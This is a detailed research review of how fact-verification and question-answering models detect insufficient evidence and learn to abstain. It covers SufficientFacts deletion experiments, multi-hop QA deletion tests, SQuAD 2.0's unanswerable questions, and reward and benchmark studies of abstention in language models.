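Atanasova and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC. From each test set, they kept only the claims that all three models labelled correctly with the full evidence, so any later error had to come from deleting part of that evidence.

A program then removed either a whole sentence or a phrase that a sentence can lose and still be grammatical. These phrases were prepositional phrases, subordinate clauses, and modifiers that were nouns, adjectives, adverbs, numbers or dates. The program removed only phrases from VitaminC because its evidence consists of single sentences. The researchers did not replace words because a new word could itself affect the prediction.

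One FEVER claim is that the film *Colombiana* was released on 1 October 2001. The evidence gives the release date as 1 October 2011, which refutes the claim. Deleting the year leaves "1st October", which fits the claim but doesn't establish it, so the correct label becomes NEI. Deleting the day and month instead leaves "2011", which still refutes the claim. Both deletions remove part of a date, so the type of phrase deleted doesn't determine the new label, and a person has to check it.

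### How annotators decided what was still enough

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each claim and its evidence, with the deleted words in red. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for sufficient_facts*, they could judge the remaining evidence sufficient because the deleted words were irrelevant, sufficient because it repeated the deleted information, or insufficient. They were told not to use their own knowledge. If at least two of the three workers judged the remaining evidence insufficient, the label became NEI. Otherwise, the original label stayed.

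Agreement among the workers was higher than for FEVER or HoVer, with a Fleiss' κ (a version of κ for more than two annotators) of 0.81. The workers may have had an easier question, because they could see what was missing and only had to decide whether it mattered, while a verifier sees only what remains. Their labels also assume that the full evidence settled the claim.

The resulting dataset is called SufficientFacts. The paper's results cover 3,000 examples, although the released files contain 2,600.

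### When three models agree

Atanasova and colleagues grouped the deletions by how the models responded and had workers judge 1,000 from each group.

| Verdicts on the shortened evidence | Not enough | Enough, deleted words irrelevant | Enough, information repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three models found it sufficient | 430 | 524 | 46 |
| All three models answered NEI | 972 | 18 | 10 |
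| The models disagreed | 823 | 150 | 27 |

The three models were almost always right when they all answered NEI, but wrong 43% of the time when they all still judged the evidence sufficient. Most of these errors occurred when a sentence had been deleted. The unanimous verdict was wrong in 275 of 400 such cases, compared with 155 of 600 for deleted phrases.

Deleting sentences from HoVer evidence produced the most errors, 156 in 200 cases. The researchers suggest that models struggle to combine facts from several sentences. The dataset may also contribute, because deleting a HoVer sentence nearly always removes necessary information. Workers judged the remaining evidence insufficient in 543 of 600 cases, so a verdict of "sufficient" would rarely be right.

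All three models missed a deletion in the evidence about the claim that Atlantic Records originally released Celine Dion's album *Unison*. The full evidence gives a release date of 2 April 1990 and names Columbia Records, which refutes the claim. Without "by Columbia Records", the evidence no longer identifies the company. BERT labelled the claim refuted with the full evidence but supported after the deletion. It apparently treated the missing contradiction as agreement, perhaps because the remaining words match the claim closely.

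The models were worst at noticing deleted adverbs (21%) and best at noticing deleted dates (63%). These percentages are probably the share of cases that all three models got right, since that share is 48% across all phrase deletions. The difference makes sense because a year that appears in the claim but not in the evidence is easy to spot. A missing adverb is harder to notice. For example, many readers would accept evidence that someone "revised" a screenplay as support for the claim that he "heavily revised" it, since nearly all of the claim matches.

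Atanasova and colleagues suspected that the models relied on patterns in the claims or on stored knowledge, so they also tested the models without any evidence. On HoVer, BERT still labelled 36% of the claims supported, compared with 23% for RoBERTa and 14% for ALBERT. On FEVER and VitaminC, the models gave a verdict other than NEI on fewer than 4% of claims. Claims alone therefore seem to explain few of the errors on those two datasets, and the evidence left after partial removal probably matters more, although an empty evidence field may itself prompt an NEI verdict.

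### Why 43% is not a natural error rate

The groups are the same size because the researchers sampled them that way. Let a be the share of all deletions after which the three models still find the evidence sufficient, b the share after which they all answer NEI, and d the share on which they disagree. Of the deletions that make evidence insufficient, the share that all three models miss is

0.430a / (0.430a + 0.972b + 0.823d).

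The overall miss rate is 19% if the three groups are equal in size. It would be 66% if 80% of deletions left all three verdicts decided and the other two groups had 10% each. Atanasova and colleagues don't report the groups' natural shares, so the actual rate is unknown. The detection rates for adverbs and dates also depend on the sampling. Every model had labelled these claims correctly with full evidence, so they may be easier than average.

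### Turning deletions into training data

The researchers then used deletions to train the verifiers. To train BERT, for example, they did the following:

1. Take a claim with evidence that supports or refutes it. This pair is the anchor.
2. Delete a phrase or sentence from the evidence. Keep the result as a negative example, one with insufficient evidence, only if RoBERTa and ALBERT both answer NEI.
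3. Find a distractor, the sentence in the same document that shares the most words with the claim. Add it to the full evidence to make a positive example, which is still sufficient.
4. Use the distractor alone as a second negative example.

The last two steps discourage a verifier from relying on word overlap, because the same overlapping sentence appears once with sufficient evidence and once without it.

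The simpler training method, counterfactual data augmentation, adds these examples to the training set. Positive examples keep the anchor's label, and negative examples get the label NEI, or "not supported" in HoVer.

The other method uses a contrastive loss and gives the negative examples no label. The verifier represents each claim-evidence pair as a vector v by averaging the word vectors in its last layer. Training moves the anchor's vector closer to the positive example's vector v⁺ and away from the negative examples' vectors vₖ⁻. If s is the cosine similarity of two vectors minus a constant τ, the loss is

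−log σ(s(v, v⁺)) − Σₖ log σ(1 − s(v, vₖ⁻)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The researchers set τ to 1.5. Lowering a negative example's cosine similarity from 0.9 to 0.1 then reduces its part of the loss from 0.18 to 0.09. (The paper prints the formula without the minus signs, but minimizing that version would move the vectors in the wrong directions.) They add this loss to the usual classification loss and train on both at once. The verifier still learns which label to output from the dataset's original examples.

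### How much the training helped

The table shows macro-F1 on SufficientFacts, averaged over three training runs. The last column shows how augmentation changed macro-F1 on each dataset's ordinary test set.

| Dataset | Model | Original training | With contrastive loss | With augmentation | Change on ordinary test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER | BERT | 59.51 | 65.79 | 67.18 | +0.70 |
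| FEVER | RoBERTa | 59.10 | 67.98 | 69.58 | +0.54 |
| FEVER | ALBERT | 63.00 | 70.83 | 68.56 | +0.64 |
| HoVer | BERT | 58.15 | 74.91 | 74.98 | +1.12 |
| HoVer | RoBERTa | 64.81 | 75.41 | 77.14 | +0.28 |
| HoVer | ALBERT | 66.28 | 72.83 | 76.12 | +2.56 |
| VitaminC | BERT | 58.51 | 62.34 | 72.93 | +1.30 |
| VitaminC | RoBERTa | 69.07 | 72.18 | 75.79 | +0.67 |
| VitaminC | ALBERT | 66.57 | 68.13 | 75.13 | +0.44 |

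Both methods helped every model on SufficientFacts, and augmentation did better in eight of the nine comparisons. The largest gain was 16.83 points, for BERT on HoVer. The paper gives 17.8 in its abstract and 17.2 in its text, but neither matches the detailed results. On the ordinary tests, the largest gain in the table is 2.56, which matches the 2.6 in the abstract but not the 3.6 in the text.

The HoVer gains are weaker evidence about NEI than they look, because HoVer merges NEI with the refuted label. Among datasets with three labels, the largest gain was 14.42 points, for BERT on VitaminC.

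The ordinary test scores matter too, because a verifier could detect more deletions by answering NEI more often. Before augmentation, for example, ALBERT detected the most cases of insufficient evidence but was also the most likely to reject evidence that was still sufficient. After augmentation, all nine ordinary scores rose slightly, so the training doesn't seem to have made the verifiers answer NEI far too often.

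### Deletions that the other models miss

A deletion becomes a negative training example only if two other models both predict NEI after it. This keeps the labels clean, since unanimous NEI predictions were right 97% of the time, but it leaves out the deletions that most need attention. None of the three models predicted NEI in 430 of the 2,225 insufficient cases in SufficientFacts, so no pair of them would have selected cases like these for training. Cases where only one model predicts NEI are also left out.

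The models could also share a shortcut. If two of them answer NEI because a deletion reduced word overlap, the third will train mainly on deletions that reduce overlap.

The results suggest that the third model learns more than its partners' existing judgments. BERT scored 74.98 on HoVer after augmentation, while a majority vote of the three original models scored 65.88. Training also seems to have weakened the overlap shortcut. In the HoVer examples that the models labelled NEI, the average overlap between claim and evidence rose from 61% to 68%, so they began to recognize insufficient evidence that looked more like the claim. Reporting the gain separately for the cases that all three original models missed would still be useful.

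### Training and testing with the same deletions

The same program made the deletions for training and for SufficientFacts, so a verifier could have learned patterns specific to that program's output. In the added training data, every passage with a deletion is insufficient, and every positive example is longer than the original. A verifier could therefore have learned to associate NEI with signs of editing or with shorter evidence.

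SufficientFacts partly controls for models recognizing edited text, because workers judged that 775 of its 3,000 deletions left enough evidence. A verifier that answered NEI to every FEVER example would have a macro-F1 of about 27, far below the 67 to 70 that the models reached with augmentation. Recognizing edited text therefore can't explain the whole gain, but it could explain part of it.

Atanasova and colleagues also ran a test without deletions, in which they replaced each claim's evidence with the most similar evidence from another claim. The correct label was always NEI. Augmentation raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 81.88% to 94.73% on FEVER, but lowered ALBERT's from 80.69% to 75.69% on VitaminC. This test isn't fully independent of the training either, because its evidence overlaps with the claim without settling it, much like the distractors the verifiers had learned to label NEI.

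A stronger test would use evidence that was insufficient without any deletion, such as SciFact abstracts that leave out the cited finding. Training could also include harmless deletions. *PROSE* (2026) uses this design for legal judgments. One shortened version of a case loses only background or repeated details and still supports the charge, while another loses necessary facts. If both kinds appeared in training, signs of editing would no longer predict the label.

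### Removing one fact from a multi-hop question

Researchers who study multi-hop questions, which require several facts to answer, delete some of the evidence to test whether a model connects those facts. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe a question about which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. One paragraph dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. If no other paragraph mentions a country becoming independent, a model can answer "India" without using the paragraph about the Cold War, which Trivedi and colleagues call disconnected reasoning.

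One test for disconnected reasoning, which means answering without connecting the necessary facts, runs the model twice, each time without one of the two facts, and takes the answer with the higher confidence score. If that answer is correct, the model didn't need to see both facts together. XLNet, a 2019 language model, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but by this measure only 17.5 of those points required connecting facts. A much simpler model earned about as many points by connecting facts, so most of XLNet's advantage came from better disconnected reasoning. The test can be unfair to a model that fills in the missing fact from memory and then connects the two properly.

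Trivedi and colleagues also used the deletions to test whether models can judge sufficiency. Each question appears with three contexts. Two of them each lack one necessary fact, and the third has both facts but lacks a randomly chosen irrelevant paragraph. All three have the same number of paragraphs, so a model can't use paragraph count as a cue, as it still can in the training data for SufficientFacts. A model gets credit for a question only if it judges all three contexts correctly, so always answering "insufficient" scores zero.

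An XLNet model trained specifically for disconnected reasoning scored 59.8 on the original task and 40.7 on the new one. These scores estimate how well a strong model could do through such reasoning. The score on the new task is still substantial because a model can check for each fact separately and call the context sufficient if it finds both, without checking that they fit together.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) included unanswerable questions in their dataset, *MuSiQue*, from the start. They composed each question from simpler ones. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" To make a question unanswerable, they picked one of its simpler questions and rebuilt the 20-paragraph context without the answer to that simpler question.

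This is more thorough than deleting one annotated paragraph, because it also removes unannotated paragraphs that contain the same answer. But it may remove more than one necessary fact. If Nujoma's name can't appear anywhere, the paragraph about his successor will probably be removed too. One of the researchers checked 50 examples by hand and agreed with the labels on 45, so some questions may be wrongly labeled as answerable or unanswerable.

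Scoring is again by pair, and a model scores zero on a pair if it misjudges either context. The table shows answer F1 for the answerable questions alone and for the pairs.

| Model | Answerable questions | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best multi-hop model | 52.3 | 34.8 |
| Sees one selected paragraph | 35.7 | 2.3 |
| Sees only the context | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Sees only the question | 4.6 | 0.0 |

The four multi-hop models lost between 14 and 18 points, while the one-paragraph model lost almost everything. The question-only model had to score zero because both versions use the same question. The one-paragraph result is more informative, since that model could often predict the answer but could hardly ever detect whether the other facts were present. As with HoVer claims that lacked a required fact, finding one relevant passage was not enough to judge whether the evidence was sufficient.

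### Deletion tests on language models

Newer language models also often keep their answers when evidence is removed. Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, made two versions of the context for multi-hop questions, one without a key sentence and one without an unimportant sentence of the same length. In their development data, models gave the same answer to both versions in 63–78% of pairs. With MuSiQue's unanswerable contexts, models repeated the correct answer 18.3–22.4% of the time, counting only questions that they had answered correctly with the full context and for which they still gave a usable answer.

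Memory seems to explain only some of these unchanged answers. Lei and Liu examined 751 pairs in which the answer stayed the same even though the deletion removed the only mention of the answer or of an entity linking the facts. With no context, the models answered 87 of these correctly. They may have guessed others from the remaining text, and an unchanged answer can also be wrong both before and after the deletion.

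A model can keep its answer even when deleting a sentence changes its predictions. Before writing an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Lei and Liu compared these probabilities before and after each deletion. In pairs with unchanged answers, the key deletion changed the probabilities more than the control deletion 82.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. The experiment did not test abstention directly, since the models received an ordinary question-answering prompt, and the annotated sentence may not always have been necessary. All the models were open and had at most 14 billion parameters.

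Asking models to abstain may not be enough, even with larger models. In *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), researchers removed information needed to solve linguistic puzzles. Three leading models almost never declined to answer, despite instructions to do so when the context was insufficient. Some answers were correct even with no context, so a few puzzles may have been familiar or guessable.

In *Compression-Aware Abstention*, Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether training is specific to a deletion method. They used compressors, programs that save memory by discarding parts of a language model's context. For two-step MuSiQue questions, they located the short phrases containing the answer to each step. The model should answer if at least 80% of every phrase survived compression, and refuse if less than 30% of any phrase survived. They left out the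 cases in between.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on deletions made by one compressor, KVzip, and then tested on deletions made by others. The table shows how often the model correctly answered or refused when half the context remained. At this level, answering and refusing are each correct about half the time, so a model can't do well by always refusing.

| Test deletions | Trained on KVzip only | Trained on three compressors |
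| --- | --- | --- |
| KVzip | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Expected Attention | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| SnapKV, without access to the question | 0.46 | 0.64 |

These tests have only 39 to 48 examples each, but the larger experiment shows the same pattern. Training on KVzip deletions transferred well to Expected Attention, which keeps many of the same words, and poorly to SnapKV, which keeps fewer of them. Training on all three compressors fixed 82 of the 89 cases in which the model had correctly refused with KVzip but invented an answer with SnapKV.

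The mixed training set included SnapKV deletions and was more than three times as large, which could explain the improvement. But deleting words at random, without adding examples, also transferred better to SnapKV than training on KVzip alone. The weakness therefore seems to come from training on only one pattern of deletion. Atanasova and colleagues trained on deletions of several kinds of phrases and sentences, which may help, but they didn't test the verifiers on deletions made by another program.

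Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari also checked whether their model refused simply because the context was short. For each of 22 questions, they made two contexts of equal length, one with the half that KVzip ranked most important and one with the rest. The model trained on three compressors refused all 22 questions when given only the less important half but answered when given the more important half, so length alone can't explain the refusals.

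Small gaps in the evidence remained difficult to detect. When 80% of the context was kept, only seven test questions lacked the necessary evidence, and the KVzip-trained model invented answers to the same four in all three training runs. The labels can also miss these gaps, because an answer phrase can remain after the fact that connects it to the question is removed. The labels matched a language model's judgment of sufficiency in 80% of 400 cases, and most disagreements were of this kind.

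## What language models learn from training to abstain

Question-answering datasets have the same problem as fact-verification datasets. Someone has to create questions that a passage can't answer, and a model trained on them may learn to recognize traces of how they were created instead of learning to judge the passage. Language models can also answer from memory, so some training methods teach a model to decline when it lacks knowledge, and others when the passage lacks information.

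### SQuAD 2.0 and its unanswerable questions

In the original SQuAD, the answer to every question appears in an accompanying Wikipedia paragraph, so a model only has to pick the phrase that best fits the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 unanswerable questions to make SQuAD 2.0. Crowd workers read a paragraph and its existing questions, then wrote up to five new ones that the paragraph couldn't answer. Each new question had to mention something from the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whales and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph doesn't give, but a careless reader might answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

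Questions written under these rules were harder for models than those produced by automatic methods. One such method paired questions with other paragraphs from the same article, and another swapped names, numbers and antonyms within questions. The best of three models had an F1 of 83.0 and 89.6 on datasets built with these methods, but 67.6 with the workers' questions. A model that always abstained would have scored about 50.

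Rajpurkar and colleagues also sorted 100 of the unanswerable questions by hand.

| What makes the question unanswerable | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A different name, number or date | 21% | The passage gives a projection from a third report, and the question asks about the fourth |
| An antonym | 20% | The passage explains why rainforests spread, and the question asks why they declined |
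| A mutually exclusive condition | 15% | A service is free with some packages, and the question asks what is free unconditionally |
| An added or removed negation | 9% | The passage describes outsourced pharmacy work, and the question asks what was never outsourced |
| An impossible condition | 4% | Troops left a city and came back, and the question asks when they left for good |
| The passage implies no answer | 24% | The passage names the bacterium behind the Black Death, and the question asks who discovered it |
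| Nothing, because it is answerable | 7% | – |

In the first five rows, which make up 69% of the sample, a detail in the question conflicts with the passage. Only the 24% in the sixth row resemble hard insufficient evidence, where the passage is on topic but lacks the needed fact. A question about why rainforests declined, paired with a passage on how they spread, is closer to a refuted claim than to an NEI claim.

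### Weak cues in the question, strong cues in the pair

Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, measured how well models can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones with and without the document. They compared SQuAD 2.0 with Natural Questions, whose questions are Google searches, and TyDi QA, for which speakers of 11 languages wrote questions. The people who asked the questions in Natural Questions and TyDi QA wanted to know the answer and hadn't seen the document.

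| Dataset | Guessing | Question only | Question and document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0% | 63.0% | 94.1% |
| Natural Questions | 58.9% | 72.7% | 82.5% |
| TyDi QA | 58.2% | 70.2% | 79.4% |

The question-only classifier beat guessing by 12 to 14 points on all three datasets. Systems that also read the document gained another 31 points on SQuAD 2.0, but only 9 or 10 on the other two. Part of that difference comes from length, since SQuAD 2.0 supplies a single paragraph while a Natural Questions document averages 131 paragraphs. The systems that read the documents also differed between datasets.

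A question can give almost no clue by itself about whether it is answerable and still be easy to classify alongside its passage. Suppose one passage gives a projection from the third report, another gives one from the fourth, and both are paired with a question about each report. Each question is answerable with one passage and unanswerable with the other, so a question-only classifier gets half of the four pairs right. The rule "abstain if the question's number is missing from the passage" gets all four right. It would fail on the question about who discovered the bacterium, because everything mentioned in that question is in the passage.

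Asai and Choi suggest that the workers imitated answerable questions well, which kept the question-only score low. They also cite a 2019 analysis by Mark Yatskar, who found that many of the unanswerable questions read as if the questioner were confused, with made-up entities, contradictory facts or the wrong topic. Models of the time could already detect such confusion in a short passage.

However, mismatched details can't explain the whole 94.1%. About half of the test questions are unanswerable, so even a model that made no mistakes on the answerable half must have classified at least 88% of the unanswerable ones correctly. If the hand-sorted sample is representative, clashing and mislabelled questions make up 76% of the unanswerable ones, so the model also correctly classified at least half of those whose passage implies no answer.

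The question-only cues in Natural Questions resemble those in FEVER claims that look impossible to verify. Asai and Choi examined 50 questions that both the question-only classifier and the full model classified correctly. About a third were too vague or weren't valid questions, 13% contained telltale wording such as "which of the following", and 14% asked for things like a top-ten list, which a single paragraph rarely provides.

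### Random passages and related passages

A system that searches for its evidence always receives some text, so it needs training examples in which the text doesn't help. In *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) trained T5-XL, a 2019 language model, to output "unanswerable" when a question from Natural Questions was paired with a random passage. They then tested it on passages closer to the question's topic.

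ChatGPT wrote these passages, each one or two sentences long. Some discuss the question without answering it. One passage for the question of who plays King Joffrey praises the actor's performance but never names him. Others mention the answer in an unrelated context, such as a scene of Jack Gleeson walking through Dublin. The table shows how often the model correctly abstained.

| Training data | Random passage | Passage discusses the question | Passage mentions the answer |
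| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random passages | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| Random passages and SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The first row shows the same pattern as SciFact, where a verifier trained on random passages missed most of the hard cases. The model seems to have learned to abstain when the passage is off topic. That rule works less well when an off-topic passage contains the answer, perhaps because the model recognizes an answer it has already learned.

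The apparently complete fix in the second row lacks a control. Abdumalikov and colleagues report no accuracy on answerable questions, so the model may have become too cautious. A model that declined to answer whenever a passage was in ChatGPT's style would also score 100% on the last two columns. The added SQuAD 2.0 examples were all unanswerable, so the model might also have learned to answer only when a pair looks like Natural Questions. Testing it on generated passages that contain the answer would show whether it relies on these cues.

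A third set of passages discusses the question and then mentions the answer without connecting the two. The model gave the correct answer 70.7% of the time, although nothing in the passage supported it. An ordinary accuracy score would count these answers as successes. When a wrong name of the same type took the answer's place, the model still picked that name 60.2% of the time. Familiarity with the answer therefore explains only about 10 points of the error. The model mostly picked a name of the right type from a passage on the right topic.

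### Gaps in knowledge and gaps in the context

Training a model to abstain requires a label for each example, which can describe either what the model knows or what the context supports. To teach a model the limits of its knowledge, a researcher asks it questions without any context, marks the ones it gets wrong and trains it to decline those. These labels depend on the model, so a better-informed model would get different ones. R-Tuning, a method from 2024, uses labels of this kind, as does the trivia training in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. If the aim is to teach a model to judge evidence, the label depends only on the question and the context, so it is the same for every model.

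The two kinds of training agree on some examples and conflict on others.

| Model knows the answer | Context is sufficient | Target when training on knowledge | Target when training on context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Answer | Answer |
| Yes | No | Answer | Abstain |
| No | Yes | Abstain | Answer |
| No | No | Abstain | Abstain |

Only the two middle rows can show which rule a model follows. If a test mostly pairs obscure questions with poor contexts and well-known ones with good contexts, a model will score well with either rule. Mistakes in these rows are also the ones that matter in a search system. In the second row, the answer may be right, but a user who follows the citation won't find support for it. In the third, the system has found the answer but doesn't give it.

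### Training on a chain of contexts

In September 2026, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, published a method that trains directly on the context. They turned each of 2,400 multi-hop questions into a chain of four contexts:

- C0 is unrelated or weakly related to the question.
- C1 is on topic but lacks a required fact.
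- C2 is the first context that supports the answer.
- C3 adds redundant support or harmless extra text to C2.

The model should abstain on C0 and C1 and answer on C2 and C3. The question stays the same, so the model can't decide from the question alone. The chains came in equal numbers from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop dataset.

For each context, Sato and colleagues compare the model's probability of starting the correct answer a with its probability of producing an abstention token r:

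sᵢ = log p(a | q, Cᵢ) − log p(r | q, Cᵢ).

A positive score favours answering. Ordinary training on the four targets doesn't guarantee a clear change between C1 and C2, so they add a loss for that step:

L_flip = max(0, s₁ + m) + max(0, m − s₂).

With a margin m of 1, scores of s₁ = −0.5 and s₂ = 0.4 have the correct signs but still give a loss of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The loss is zero only when s₁ is at most −1 and s₂ is at least 1. Other terms keep C0 and C1 negative, limit any drop in the score from C2 to C3, and discourage abstention on ordinary answerable questions.

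Sato and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and compared their method with three others that used the same questions. The first trained only on sufficient contexts. The second adapted SEAL, a 2025 method that teaches a model a rejection token and uses that token's probability while generating the answer. The third adapted R-Tuning, using labels for whether the model should be sure of its answer.

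| Training | Abstains on C0 and C1 | Answers on C2 | Stable on C3 | First answers at C2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary training | 0.934 | 0.833 | 0.719 | 0.807 |
| SEAL-style | 0.925 | 0.930 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| R-Tuning-style | 0.904 | 0.570 | 0.456 | 0.412 |
| Sufficient contexts only | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.658 | 0.000 |

Boundary training had the best score in the last column, which requires the model to withhold its answer at both C0 and C1 and then give it at C2. Dividing that column by the share of questions answered at C2 shows that the boundary-trained model was more consistent within a chain. It had withheld its answer at both C0 and C1 on 97% of the questions it answered at C2, compared with 84% for the SEAL-style model. But it also failed to answer more questions at C2, 17% compared with 7%.

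The boundary-trained model's weakest result is on C3, where Sato and colleagues added redundant text to evidence that was already sufficient. Its score turned negative or dropped sharply in 28% of chains. A model that judged sufficiency would have kept its answer, because extra support can't make sufficient evidence insufficient. Sato and colleagues think the penalty for such drops was too weak.

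On ordinary answerable questions, the boundary-trained model abstained 23.4% of the time and the SEAL-style model 23.6%. Some of these abstentions may have been correct. The researchers limited contexts to 1,400 characters, and if they also cut the ordinary questions' contexts to that length, some would have lacked the facts needed to answer.

The second test used unanswerable questions that the researchers had held out of training. The table shows how often each model gave an unsupported answer.

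| Training | All | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary training | 9.5% | 18.0% | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| SEAL-style | 10.1% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| R-Tuning-style | 16.3% | 22.6% | 15.4% | 10.8% |
| Sufficient contexts only | 77.8% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 83.7% |

Training with insufficient contexts matters, since a model trained without them gave an unsupported answer more than three-quarters of the time. The top two methods differ by only 0.6 percentage points overall, and each result comes from a single training run, so chance could explain the difference.

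Every method trained on insufficient contexts did worst on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Sato and colleagues attribute this to contexts that share names with the question but lack a bridge fact, the fact that links one step of the question to the next. If a question asks where a film's director was born, the bridge fact is who directed the film. A passage may give the birthplace of someone who worked on the film without establishing that this person directed it. C1 is supposed to teach this case, so the remaining errors aren't due to a lack of such examples in training.

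Sato and colleagues call this test external, but its questions come from the same three datasets as the training chains. It shows that the models can handle new questions, but doesn't show whether they can handle new kinds of insufficiency. An automatic judge decided which answers were unsupported, and nobody checked the chains by hand. A more demanding test would use contexts from another source, such as Natural Questions documents that lack the answer. The compression experiments by Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari suggest caution, since training on one compressor's deletions carried over poorly to a compressor that kept different words.

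### Rewards and over-abstention

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own outputs and receives a score for each, so someone has to decide what abstaining is worth. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, train a system called DAC in two roles. A searcher collects documents, and a generator either answers from them or abstains. The generator's reward is

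r = s·a + (1 − s)·v,

where s is 1 if the evidence is sufficient, a is 1 if the answer is correct and v is 1 if the generator abstains. It therefore earns 1 for a correct answer from sufficient evidence or for abstaining when the evidence is insufficient, and 0 otherwise.

The reward looks balanced, but it favours abstention in a model that answers poorly. Suppose the generator gives a probability π that the evidence is sufficient, and would answer correctly with probability α if it is. Answering earns πα on average and abstaining earns 1 − π, so answering is better only if

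π > 1 / (1 + α).

With α = 0.9, answering is better than abstaining only if the evidence is at least 53% likely to be sufficient. With α = 0.5, the threshold rises to 67%. A generator can therefore do better by abstaining even when it estimates that the evidence is probably sufficient, because its estimated chance of using that evidence correctly is too low. The model's behaviour therefore also depends on its skill, even when the labels describe only the context.

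To counter this, Park and colleagues add irrelevant or loosely related documents to sufficient evidence and still reward only a correct answer. They support this with a model in which the generator accepts evidence up to a difficulty threshold. If all the sufficient evidence in training is easy, no optimal strategy accepts harder evidence. Including enough examples with hard but sufficient evidence raises the threshold.

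The experiments support this. Without the added documents, the generator declined more often when it should have answered. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on seven question sets fell from 47.2% to 44.6%, below the 45.6% of the best competing systems. Park and colleagues turned abstention off for the accuracy tests, so the drop comes from the generator learning less about how to answer, not from refusals.

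The added documents appear only with sufficient evidence, so a generator could learn to answer whenever it receives many documents. The positive examples in the deletion experiments by Atanasova and colleagues had the same weakness. Adding the same number of documents to insufficient evidence would remove this weakness.

DAC's test for sufficient evidence is a bigger concern. A program checks whether any document contains the reference answer as a string. By that standard, the scene with Jack Gleeson in Dublin is sufficient evidence for who played King Joffrey, and a generator that rightly abstained would receive no reward. The program also counts evidence as sufficient if the generator's own answer matches the reference, so a correct answer from memory earns the full reward even if no document supports it. The reward therefore mixes the middle rows of the earlier table, and the generator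 can be rewarded for ignoring gaps in the context when it knows the answer. Park and colleagues chose this check to save computing time and acknowledge that it can accept incidental matches.

Despite this, DAC's abstentions carry some information. When the researchers forced the generator to answer questions it had declined, its accuracy was much lower. A separate language model, which judged sufficiency by reading the evidence, agreed with DAC's decisions more often than with those of the competing systems. This comparison favors DAC, because the competing systems had no abstention training and the researchers counted them as abstaining when they kept searching until they ran out of turns.

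### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some are unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, they assume something false, or the model's training data is out of date. The category closest to insufficient evidence is "underspecified context", in which the question lacks a key detail that would make it answerable. A language model judged whether each response counted as abstention and agreed with human judgements 88% of the time.

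The researchers made some of these questions by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. The remaining question may ask how many apples are left without giving any numbers. Such a question is closer to placeholder evidence than to a near miss, and would be trivial for a trained verifier. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, often invented the missing numbers.

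Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. When the researchers raised the reasoning limit for one of them, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it solved more of the answerable problems, but abstention on the unanswerable ones didn't improve on one dataset and got worse on another. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. A prompt that described when to abstain helped, with little increase in unnecessary refusals.

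Kirichenko and colleagues traced the effect through the published training stages of Tülu 3, an open model. Early stages improved abstention on most kinds of questions but made it worse on underspecified context, possibly because the training data contained few such prompts. The last stage, which rewards verifiably correct answers, lowered abstention again. They suspect the reward caused this drop, which is plausible because if a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess can score higher than an abstention but never lower.

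The models in these experiments, including GPT-4o and o1, date from 2024 and early 2025 and are now far from the best available. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues tested newer open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026). They used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, whose unanswerable questions are school mathematics problems with one quantity removed. Every reasoning model was still worse at abstaining than at answering, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. Across six model pairs, the versions without reasoning training were better at abstaining than at answering. People who judged a small sample of the questions abstained more reliably than any of the reasoning models.

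The reasoning models usually noticed the problem. They first mentioned the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then carried on and often answered anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore reward a model for stopping once it has noticed:

r = 0.5 + 0.5·acc − 0.5·(n − k)/n.

Here acc is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that first mentions the gap in sentence 5 and abstains after 20 sentences gets a reward of 0.625. If it abstains after sentence 6, the reward is 0.917. A model could also raise its reward by delaying its first mention of the gap, but the researchers found that this didn't happen.

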